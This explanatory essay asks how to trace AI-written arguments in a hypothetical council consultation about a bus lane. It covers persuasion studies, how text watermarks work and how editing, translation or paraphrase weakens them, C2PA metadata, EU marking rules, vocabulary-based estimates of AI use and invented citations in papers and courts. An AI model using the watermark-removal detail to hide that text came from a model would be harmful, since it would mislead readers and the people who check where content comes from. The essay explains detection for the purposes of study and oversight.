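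In an early experiment, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*) paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation for online conversations. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person more polite or understanding ways to phrase their messages, and people accepted two-thirds of its suggestions. Their partners became more willing to respect political opponents, but views on gun policy did not shift systematically. The assistant was meant to change only the tone of messages, so the results don't show how AI-generated arguments affect readers when a person sends them.

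In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that took a side on a topic, then discussed the same topic with a person. That person worked for the researchers and had instructions to disagree at first, so the study could not measure whether the chatbot's arguments persuaded a second listener.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured opinions before an AI-guided reflection, after it, and again after a group discussion. Opinions shifted by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale after the reflection, compared with 0.24 in the control condition. But people in the control condition shifted more during the discussion, so the total change was about the same in both conditions. Measuring opinions only before and after the reflection would have overstated the AI's lasting effect.

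Transmission chains come closer to what happened on Mill Road. One person passes a text to the next, who passes on their own version, and researchers record what survives. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes chains of 100 retellings by AI. Human readers found the resulting text more polished and credible, although it had lost factual detail. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) mixes people and AI in the same chain, but for creative writing. Researchers could use the same method to start some chains with an AI-assisted letter and others with an unaided one, have readers retell the letters to others, and compare the listeners' opinions a month later.

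Such an experiment would need many people because the effect shrinks at every step. Suppose the Mill Road letter moves its readers by 5 points, half of them mention it to one neighbour each, and hearing the argument has half the effect of reading it. The average effect on the neighbours would be 1.25 points. If 40% of that lasted a month, 0.5 points would remain. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a margin of error of 0.5 points would require about 19,000 neighbours in each group, just to compare the letter with no letter.

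## Can a watermark or provenance record show that an argument came from a model?

The officer still has the Mill Road letter, and AI companies can make its wording easier to trace. They can watermark a model's word choices so that a matching detector can find the pattern, or attach a signed note to a file. Writing software can also save a history of how a document was written. These methods provide evidence only about the letter's origin.

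### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described an early design that is still the easiest to follow. The model writes each token in four steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as usual.
2. A program puts the previous token through a fixed calculation (a hash) and uses the result to start a random number generator.
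3. The generator sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens, often half.
4. The program adds a small amount, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model picks its next token using the adjusted scores.

Suppose the model has written "delivery vans will" and gives "divert" and "turn" a 50% chance each of coming next. If "divert" is green and "turn" is red, a δ of 2 multiplies the odds of "divert" by about 7.4, which raises its chance to 88%. The boost has little effect where only one word fits. If the model gives "Road" a 99% chance after "Mill" and "Road" is red, the model still writes it at least 93% of the time. The lists change with every token, so the watermark doesn't favour any one word throughout the letter.

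The detector doesn't need the model, only the rule for making the lists. It rebuilds the list for each position in the text and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the detector calculates how far the count is above chance:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $G$ is the number of green ones. The numerator is the excess of $G$ over its expected value, and the denominator is the standard deviation of $G$ in unmarked text.

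In a letter of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, with γ = 0.5, an unaided writer would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1. If the letter has 130 green tokens, z = 30 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4. By this formula, only about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts would exceed it.

Suppose the resident replaces half of the tokens with their own words. The 100 surviving tokens include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new tokens include about 50 by chance. The expected green count falls to 115 and z to about 2.1. That is below even a lenient threshold of 2.33, which 1% of human-written texts would exceed, although about four in ten such letters would still exceed it by chance. The calculation assumes that the resident kept some passages whole and rewrote others. Small edits throughout the letter would weaken the signal more, because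 each changed token also changes the green list for the next one.

When the neighbour repeats the point about the vans from memory, all the words are the neighbour's own, so the expected count in 200 tokens is 100 and z is about 0. No detector of this kind can connect the neighbour's version with the chatbot, however closely the argument matches.

In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with a small language model and a δ of 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at the threshold of 4. It mostly missed passages where the model had few words to choose from, often because it was repeating text it had memorised.

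Some early results also suggested that watermarks can survive editing. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that a watermark was still detectable after people heavily paraphrased the text, because they tended to leave fragments of the original. But the detector needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, and many letters to a council are shorter.

The formula can underestimate the false-positive rate. If a letter contains "Mill Road" ten times and "Road" is green after "Mill", a simple count includes ten green tokens, although they amount to only one independent observation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score wrongly flags more texts than expected, and describes a more exact test.

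### SynthID-Text

In 2024, Google DeepMind published another design, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. It chooses words through a tournament. In a simplified version, the model draws four candidates for the next word using its normal probabilities, say "divert", "turn", "divert" and "detour". A secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking score for each word in each round. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, a coin toss settles ties, and the model writes the overall winner. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether the words in a text scored higher than chance would explain.

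A word that the model is very unlikely to choose rarely enters the tournament, and a word that is nearly certain to be chosen fills every place. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random to the players, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether they came from its digits. Anthropic also says that Google DeepMind tried the watermark on part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

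SynthID-Text also skips the watermark for the next word when the same run of tokens comes up again, as Desyatirikov (2026) explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test*.

### Marked text in 2026

Anthropic introduced a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. The company applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit marking to one region. By early December, the list of marked models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* ran from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. According to the page, text from six of the older models may lack a reliable watermark if developers change certain settings.

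OpenAI followed in October with its own system, textGrain. The company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI is marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for eligible users in the European Union. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that developers anywhere who build on certain OpenAI models can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default.

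If Mill Road is in England, whether the letter has a watermark depends on which chatbot the resident used. A letter written with Claude would normally have one, but a letter written with ChatGPT would not. A company that sells planning objections written by an OpenAI model could choose whether to watermark them. An officer's count of watermarked letters would therefore depend partly on which products residents use, as well as on how many use AI.

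The officer probably couldn't run the test anyway. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply for its detector, and decides case by case. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. A local reporter could apply to Anthropic more easily than a council could, since the list doesn't mention local authorities.

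Each detector also works only with its own company's key. A negative result from Anthropic doesn't rule out that the resident used ChatGPT, so someone who wanted to rule out every major chatbot would have to ask each company.

### Testing a watermark without the key

Outsiders have little way to check whether a company's watermark is present. Desyatirikov tried in September 2026, using only prompts and responses, by asking Claude to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark influences each token choice based partly on the tokens just before it, so changing the number should change which fruit the model tends to pick.

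Ten versions of this test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is marked. Experiments on an open model revealed one possible reason. If the software treats a number in the prompt as a phrase that has already appeared, it turns the watermark off in the part of the text that the test checks and leaves it on elsewhere.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that Claude had to put the number together itself. How often Fable picked its usual fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on certain digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also varied as much as Fable did.

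Later evidence makes a watermark more likely. After Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, one of them began to show a variation of the same size, without any refusals. The ten failed tests are still a good reason not to treat an outsider's negative result as proof that a model has no watermark.

### Short and edited letters

Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for its own detector in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. With the threshold set so that about 1% of unmarked texts would be wrongly flagged, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to phrase things. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

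These rates are lower than the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported in 2023, even though OpenAI allowed far more false positives. The 2023 experiment used a small model and a strong bias towards green words. A company whose customers care about the quality of the prose has reason to use a weaker bias. More capable models may also concentrate more probability on one next word, so a watermark can change fewer word choices.

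The fall to 17% after a change to one word in four is plausible if each word's score depends on the words before it. In Desyatirikov's reference version of SynthID-Text, the four preceding tokens help to determine each token's score. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, a given token and the four before it all survive only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), and only those tokens keep their full signal. OpenAI's system may use a different number of tokens, so this is a rough guide to why light editing has such a large effect.

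If residents edit as little as the writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, most letters will reach the council with their wording nearly intact, and length will be a bigger obstacle to detecting the watermark than editing. The Mill Road resident edited more, deleting two of the four arguments. Deleting whole paragraphs leaves the watermark in the others but shortens the text, and a detector that finds 95% of 400-token passages may find only 80% of 200-token passages.

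Translation can add a watermark to a person's writing or remove one from Claude's. If someone writes a letter in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation is fully watermarked because Claude chose every English word. If someone translates Claude's text with another tool, that tool chooses the words, and Claude's watermark may disappear.

A watermark is most likely to be lost when people are also least likely to remember that an idea came from an AI. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people usually claimed an AI's idea as their own once they had reworded it, and their sentences would have contained no watermark. Checking what residents say against a watermark detector would therefore add little for reworded arguments.

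### What a detection proves

Anthropic says that a watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it contains nothing about the user or the conversation. The officer would not learn what the resident asked for, or whether the resident or the model first mentioned the vans.

Reports differ on whether text carries a watermark when Claude only corrects its grammar. Stan (2026) writes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that it does. Axios (2026) warns in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* that press offices could add an AI watermark to their own releases by having Claude tidy them up. Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a handful of corrections may be too few to detect.

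The green-list formula shows how both can be right. Suppose Claude changes 20 of the letter's 200 tokens and copies the rest. If 65% of the new tokens are green, the expected green count is 103 and z is 0.4, which is too low for any sensible detector to report, so the watermark is present but practically undetectable. If the resident asks Claude to "make this sound better" and it rewrites every sentence, every argument is still the resident's, but the signal could be as strong as in a letter Claude wrote from scratch.

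A detection is therefore evidence about who chose the words. To find out where the argument came from, an investigator also needs the chat log or the resident's notes.

### False accusations

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations, depending on how many letters have a watermark. Suppose the council receives 1,000 letters of about 150 words each, and somebody checks them with a detector that performs as OpenAI's did. The table shows three invented situations.

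| Letters with a watermark | Found | Unmarked letters flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, unedited | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100, with a quarter of the words changed | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| 10, unedited | 8 | 10 | 55% |

In the first row, 900 letters have no watermark, and the detector wrongly flags 9 of them (1%). The last row uses the same detector, but so few letters have a watermark that most of the flags are wrong. An officer who remembers only that the test is "99% accurate on human writing" would badly misjudge the chance that a flagged resident used the chatbot.

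Running several detectors increases false flags. Three companies' detectors with independent 1% error rates would together flag about 3% of unmarked letters, or 27 out of 900. With a threshold strict enough to reach the 3-in-100,000 rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed, the council would probably see no false flags among 900 letters, but it would miss more marked letters, especially short and edited ones.

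The table counts a flag as correct whenever the letter contains a watermark. This overstates the accuracy of a flag if the accusation is that the resident's opinion came from a machine. Suppose 20 of the 80 residents in the first row had used the chatbot to translate or redraft their own arguments. The accusation would then be wrong for 29 of the 89 people flagged, about a third, even though the detector had made only 9 mistakes.

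Those 20 people would not be a random sample of residents. In 2024, The Decoder reported OpenAI's concern that a watermark could unfairly affect non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English. The unfairness would come from correct detections, because these people have more reason than others to ask for help with wording. They would run no extra risk of being flagged if they wrote unaided, since a watermark detector doesn't react to a person's natural style.

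OpenAI kept its detector off the public web partly because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks. The restriction prevents some careless accusations, but it also means a wrongly accused resident can't easily run the test themselves.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its contents, such as the date and the name of the program that made it. Anyone can change ordinary metadata, but a digital signature makes changes detectable. A company's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file's contents and metadata, then signs the fingerprint with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the company signed this metadata for this file and that neither has changed since.

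Many companies use an open standard for provenance records called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Claude attaches a record called a Content Credential to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, and Anthropic offers a free checker. A record is easier to interpret than a watermark because it doesn't depend on a threshold. An intact signature from Anthropic is close to conclusive evidence that Claude made or processed the file, but it doesn't show who had the idea.

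The evidence is also easy to lose. OpenAI notes that uploads, downloads, screenshots and changes of format can remove or break C2PA metadata. If the resident copies the paragraphs from a chat window into an email, only the characters move, and there was never a file to sign. A letter saved as a document could hold a signed note, but the note would be lost if the council's web form asked people to paste their comments into a box.

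Metadata is therefore a poor tool for tracing letters, and a missing credential is almost no evidence of how someone wrote one. Metadata could help with a leaflet. If the resident asked Claude for one showing vans outside the school and emailed the original image to the council, an officer could check its origin in seconds.

### Writing histories

A writing history is a record of how a document changed, such as the version history that many word processors keep. It might show that the resident opened a blank page at 19:02, pasted in 310 words at 19:04, deleted two paragraphs and typed a sentence about their shop. The history of a letter composed from scratch would instead show typing spread over half an hour, with false starts and rearranged sentences.

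Such a record proves when text entered the document and whether someone typed or pasted it. It doesn't prove where typed words came from, since the resident could have had the chatbot open in another window or on a phone. Pasted text is ambiguous too, because people also paste in their own drafts from other programs. The strongest evidence comes from matching the history with a chat log. Together they could show that the chatbot made the point about the vans at 19:03 and that it appeared in the letter a minute later.

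Histories can also capture an idea that someone has reworded, which watermarks and metadata can't. The logs that Bhat and colleagues analysed recorded every suggestion on the writer's screen, including those the writer rejected. If a suggestion about delivery vans appeared and the resident then wrote about vans in entirely different words, a log like that would show that the suggestion came first. That alone wouldn't prove that the suggestion gave the resident the idea, since the resident may already have been planning to write about vans.

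The council receives only the final letter, while its edit history stays in the resident's account until the resident deletes it or the software discards old versions. The resident could share the history, but it might reveal abandoned drafts and private remarks, and that is a lot to ask for an objection to a bus lane. People who expect to need proof of their own work, such as students, have more reason to keep a record.

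A voluntary record also gives a biased picture of a group, because residents who typed every word can easily prove it and will be more willing to do so than residents who pasted. If the council asked for histories and 200 of 1,000 residents supplied them, the share of pasted text among those 200 would probably be lower than among all 1,000.

### European marking and labelling rules

European law explains much of the timing of the 2026 watermarks. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who build AI systems, to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way that makes them detectable as AI output. Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use the systems, to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

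Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to help companies comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, and each must show the authorities that its own measures are good enough (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

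*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text needs neither, but free-form text longer than 200 tokens must be watermarked. Because watermarks in such text may be less reliable, the Code allows companies to restrict their detectors to verified experts.

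According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Bontcheva said that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers and that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The resident's letter might well be long enough to reach the threshold, but a two-sentence objection in a web form would not be, even if a chatbot wrote it and thousands of people sent it.

The duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marking. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, providers that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

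Two exemptions matter for people who adopt an AI's argument as their own. One, in Article 50(2) of the Act, limits the provider's duty to mark. It covers AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing", and Stan notes that the Commission's own example is grammar correction. It also covers systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

These exemptions cover a resident who asks for a spelling check, but clearly not one who asks for four arguments against a bus lane. A resident who supplies rough notes and asks for a letter falls in between. The boundary matters because even polishing a finished paragraph changes readers' impression of the writer, as Röttger and colleagues found.

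In practice, the editing exemption may make little difference to Claude's users. Anthropic puts the watermark into the model's word choices for every task, including editing. Whether anyone can detect the watermark depends on how much text Claude rewrites.

The other exemption applies to the deployer's duty to label. A publisher can leave out the label if someone has reviewed the AI-generated text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) likewise describes the labelling duty as covering content without such review or control.

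Suppose Mill Road were in an EU country and Claude wrote an editorial against the bus lane for the local paper. If an editor read and approved the editorial and the paper took responsibility for it, the paper would not have to mention Claude. The same would apply to a council that published an AI-written summary of residents' comments after an officer had checked it. The resident would probably not have to label AI-written text even without such a check, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

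This exemption makes sense because readers can hold the editor to account for what the paper prints, whichever tool produced the first draft, and a label on everything AI had touched would soon mean very little. But it also makes arguments harder to trace. A visible label records where a text came from, even if it may do little to reduce persuasion, and the law stops requiring one when a person adopts the text as their own.

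The provider's duty to watermark has no matching exemption for text that a person takes responsibility for. If an editor approves Claude's draft with few changes, the published text will still contain a watermark. The paper's readers would see no label and couldn't run the detector, but a fact-checker with access to it might find the watermark if the editor hadn't rewritten too much.

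## What traces remain once the wording has changed?

Rewriting a chatbot's paragraphs removes most of the watermark, but the new version may still contain the same reasons, the same mistakes, or words that language models favour. These words are useful evidence mainly in large collections of text, while an unusual mistake can sometimes be traced from one document to the next.

### Estimating AI's share of many texts

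Suppose the word "multifaceted" appears in 0.1% of the sentences people write unaided and in 2% of the sentences a chatbot writes. In this year's letters to the council, it appears in 0.5% of sentences. If a share α of those sentences came from a chatbot, the observed frequency is a mixture of the other two:

$$0.5 = (1-\alpha)\times 0.1 + \alpha\times 2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{0.5-0.1}{2-0.1}\approx 0.21$$

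About 21% of the sentences would be AI-written, but the council still wouldn't know which ones. People wrote about one in six of the sentences containing "multifaceted", and 98% of the chatbot's sentences don't contain it.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used this approach on peer reviews from four AI conferences. They took the human frequencies from reviews known to be human-written, and the AI frequencies from reviews that a language model wrote using the conferences' reviewing instructions. They checked the method on mixtures whose AI share they already knew, then looked for the value of α that best explained which adjectives appeared in the new reviews.

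"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences, depending on the conference. It found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for Nature Portfolio journals. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, so the method can give some indication of when people use AI without identifying who used it.

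The estimated AI share depends heavily on how often AI text uses the word, which researchers have to guess by choosing a model and a prompt. If the residents' chatbots used "multifaceted" in only 1% of sentences, the same letters would give an estimate of 44%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two earlier studies that estimated the AI share of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%.

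### Excess words in biomedical papers

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied AI-assisted writing without generating any AI text. They borrowed the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million abstracts, they projected each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024 and compared the projection with the word's actual frequency that year.

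Kobak and colleagues found 379 style words that appeared in more 2024 abstracts than expected. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential", a much more common word, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, which suggests that at least 5.2% had gone through a language model. In the pandemic years, by contrast, nearly all the excess words were about content, such as "remdesivir". The researchers combined style words into two separate sets, one of 291 rare words and one of 10 common words, and got almost the same result from each. They estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

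That is a minimum, partly because some AI-edited abstracts would have contained a marker word anyway and so add nothing to the excess. Holzwarth and colleagues correct for this. They expected 33% of abstracts to contain "these" in December 2025, and 50% did. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so AI had edited at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of them. In general,

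$$\text{AI share} \ge \frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

The minimum gets close to the true share if nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one marker, so Holzwarth and colleagues searched for sets of words large enough to achieve that. They applied the method to 1.19 million full papers and estimate that by December 2025, 89% of papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In passages of equal length, the share was 68% in discussion sections, where authors argue for what their results mean, and 32% in methods sections.

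The 89% figure is higher than earlier estimates, and it depends on knowing how scientists would write now without AI. For one word set, the share of papers containing a marker rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, which gave an AI share of 68%. That result implies that about 84% of papers would have contained a marker without AI. If scientists' own habits had changed enough to raise that to 90%, the same data would give an AI share of only 50%.

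Holzwarth and colleagues recognise this problem but think that people's vocabulary changes more slowly than AI editing spreads. They also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used AI to help them write. The survey makes a very high share plausible, but it can't distinguish 89% from, say, 75%.

### When people adopt the words themselves

Suppose residents read so much AI text that they start using "multifaceted" in 0.5% of their own sentences, and then all stop using chatbots. The formula would still give an AI share of 21%, even though the true share would be zero.

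People can also avoid words they associate with AI. If chatbot users learn that "multifaceted" looks suspicious and delete it half the time, a true share of 21% would appear as about 10%. Groups may differ in how often they do this, which complicates comparisons between them. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean papers from 2025 involved AI, compared with 28% of British ones. Kobak and colleagues had found a similar gap, and suggest that native English speakers may use AI just as often but be better at removing its odder words.

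Written text rarely shows whether a person borrowed a word or a model supplied it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, AI-associated words became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in 8. Some journalists may have used chatbots, and others may have picked up the words from reading.

Unscripted speech is better evidence of borrowing, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since enlarged their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 737,083 hours of podcasts, which they screened for spontaneous talk. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed the same trend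 as "delve" before the chatbot's release.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this comparison predicted, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates as the supposed release, they found no such rise, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

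"Delve" later fell to 15% below the predicted level. By then, the word had become widely known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. An investigator using a list of suspicious words from 2023 would miss a lot of AI text from 2026, and might accuse the few people who still like "delve" of using AI.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. AI-associated words became moderately more common as a group, while their synonyms did not. But only five of the 20 words they could test clearly rose, and "crucial" and "realm" clearly fell. They leave open whether AI caused the change.

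Yakura and colleagues also tested for a causal effect by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to prefer certain words, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is good evidence that people can absorb words from a chatbot without realising it, but the whole test took place in one session.

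None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. A person who now says "mug" believes the same things about cups as before, and people can use "delve" when arguing for or against a bus lane. The 89% estimate has the same limit, because a model that tidies a paper's English adds marker words without changing its conclusion. The Mill Road neighbour, by contrast, adopted the chatbot's argument but not its wording. Yakura and colleagues measured only word use, though they ask whether ways of thinking might also spread unnoticed.

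### Comparing a suggestion with the final text

An investigator who has both the chatbot's answer and the resident's letter can compare them directly. The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Suppose the chatbot wrote "Delivery vans will divert past the school" and the resident wrote "Vans will end up going past the school". The two sentences contain ten different words and share five of them, so the score is 0.5. If the neighbour says "Lorries are going to cut down by where the kids are", only "the" matches the chatbot's sentence, and the score falls to 0.06.

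Other measures are meant to capture meaning. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) tested both kinds of measure. In the study, 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. Every answer was compared with the suggestion for that task, including answers by writers who had not seen it. The measures use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

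| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Writer had not seen it | Writer had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Shared words and grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

A high meaning score alone does not show that writers borrowed heavily from the AI. Writers who saw its suggestion scored 0.676, but people who had never seen it scored 0.642 because everyone was writing about the same story, and the difference could be due to chance. The rises in the other three measures are somewhat better supported, though Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory, and the result for shared words was borderline.

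After completing the task with a suggestion, 37 participants said they had used it. Of these, 22 mentioned getting direction from it and only 10 mentioned wording. Direction may be the hardest kind of influence to detect with these measures, because a writer can take an approach from the AI and carry it out in their own words. Bhat and colleagues came closer by counting the topics that appeared in both the suggestions and the essays, but a topic is much broader than a reason.

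### Matching reasons instead of words

To follow the argument about the vans, the council would have to find every letter that makes it, in any wording. One way is to split each letter into claims and have a person or a language model judge whether each claim gives the same reason the chatbot gave. The judge might miss the neighbour's sentence about lorries and kids, or wrongly match "vans will block the school crossing", which is about parking rather than diverted traffic.

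As with watermark detectors, wrong matches can outnumber correct ones when few letters make the argument. If 50 of 1,000 letters make it, a judge who finds 90% of them and wrongly matches 5% of the rest will produce 45 correct matches and about 48 wrong ones. Error rates vary by subject, so the council would need people to read a sample of its letters and count the judge's mistakes.

Even a perfect match doesn't show where an argument came from, because residents can think of it independently. What matters is how much more common the argument is among people who used a chatbot:

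$$\text{new odds of chatbot use} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{share of chatbot-assisted letters with the argument}}{\text{share of unaided letters with the argument}}$$

If 10% of residents used a chatbot, the odds that any one letter was chatbot-assisted are 1 to 9. If 60% of assisted letters and 30% of unaided ones mention the vans, a mention doubles those odds to 2 to 9, a probability of only 18%. A more unusual argument that appears in 20% of assisted letters and 0.5% of unaided ones would multiply the original odds by 40 and raise the probability to 82%.

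The council could estimate the share of chatbot answers that contain an argument by putting the question to several chatbots many times. The share of letters written without AI that contain it is harder to estimate, but letters about similar schemes from before 2022 would help, as would asking some residents to write without AI. Finding several of a chatbot's arguments together is stronger evidence than finding one, but multiplying the ratios of the two shares for each argument would overstate that evidence, because someone who worries about traffic will tend to think of several traffic problems.

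Good arguments are hard to trace because many people can think of them independently, but a mistake that nobody would make on their own is much easier to trace.

### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent references to articles or court cases. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all of them invented citations, at rates from 14% to 95%. Two lawyers are very unlikely to make up the same case name, volume and page number independently, so if an invented case appears in two documents, one writer probably copied it from the other, or both got it from the same source, which could be a model that produced it twice.

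People also garbled references before chatbots existed, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used an excess method similar to the one for words. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and measured how far the share with untraceable titles had risen above its level before language models were widely used. They estimate that in 2025 alone, the four collections they studied gained 146,932 AI-invented references, mostly a few at a time in papers whose other references were real.

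They also checked whether some of these references remained after journal publication. Among 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) with untraceable references, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published journal version. Reviewers and editors had evidently not checked them. The figure covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it doesn't show how often reviewers rejected a paper because of its references.

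### From a filing to a ruling

Courts are a good place to trace invented citations because they keep dated copies of each side's filings and the judge's decisions. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a divorce appeal in the US state of Georgia, the invented citations can be traced through four documents.

1. A wife asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before it went ahead. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist.
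2. The trial court refused the wife's request. Its order relied on two of the seven invented cases.
3. The wife appealed and pointed out the two cases. The husband's lawyer did not address the point, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. One invented case supported a request for legal fees.
4. On 30 June 2025, the appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500.

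The same two non-existent cases appear in the husband's response and then in the order, which is strong evidence that they were carried from one to the other. Where they first came from is less certain. Watkins, the judge who wrote the opinion, says the filings look like the work of generative AI, but the court could only speculate about who or what had put the cases into the order, and made no finding.

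It is also unclear whether the invented cases affected the ruling. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, so the trial judge may have signed it without reading the citations, let alone being persuaded by them. The judge might have ruled for the husband anyway. A new hearing without the invented cases gives investigators better evidence than they usually have of what would have happened, but everyone involved now knows about the mistake.

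In two federal cases from the same summer, the judges' own staff introduced the AI text. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote in a letter that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order. That order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Both judges said that staff had released an early draft by mistake.

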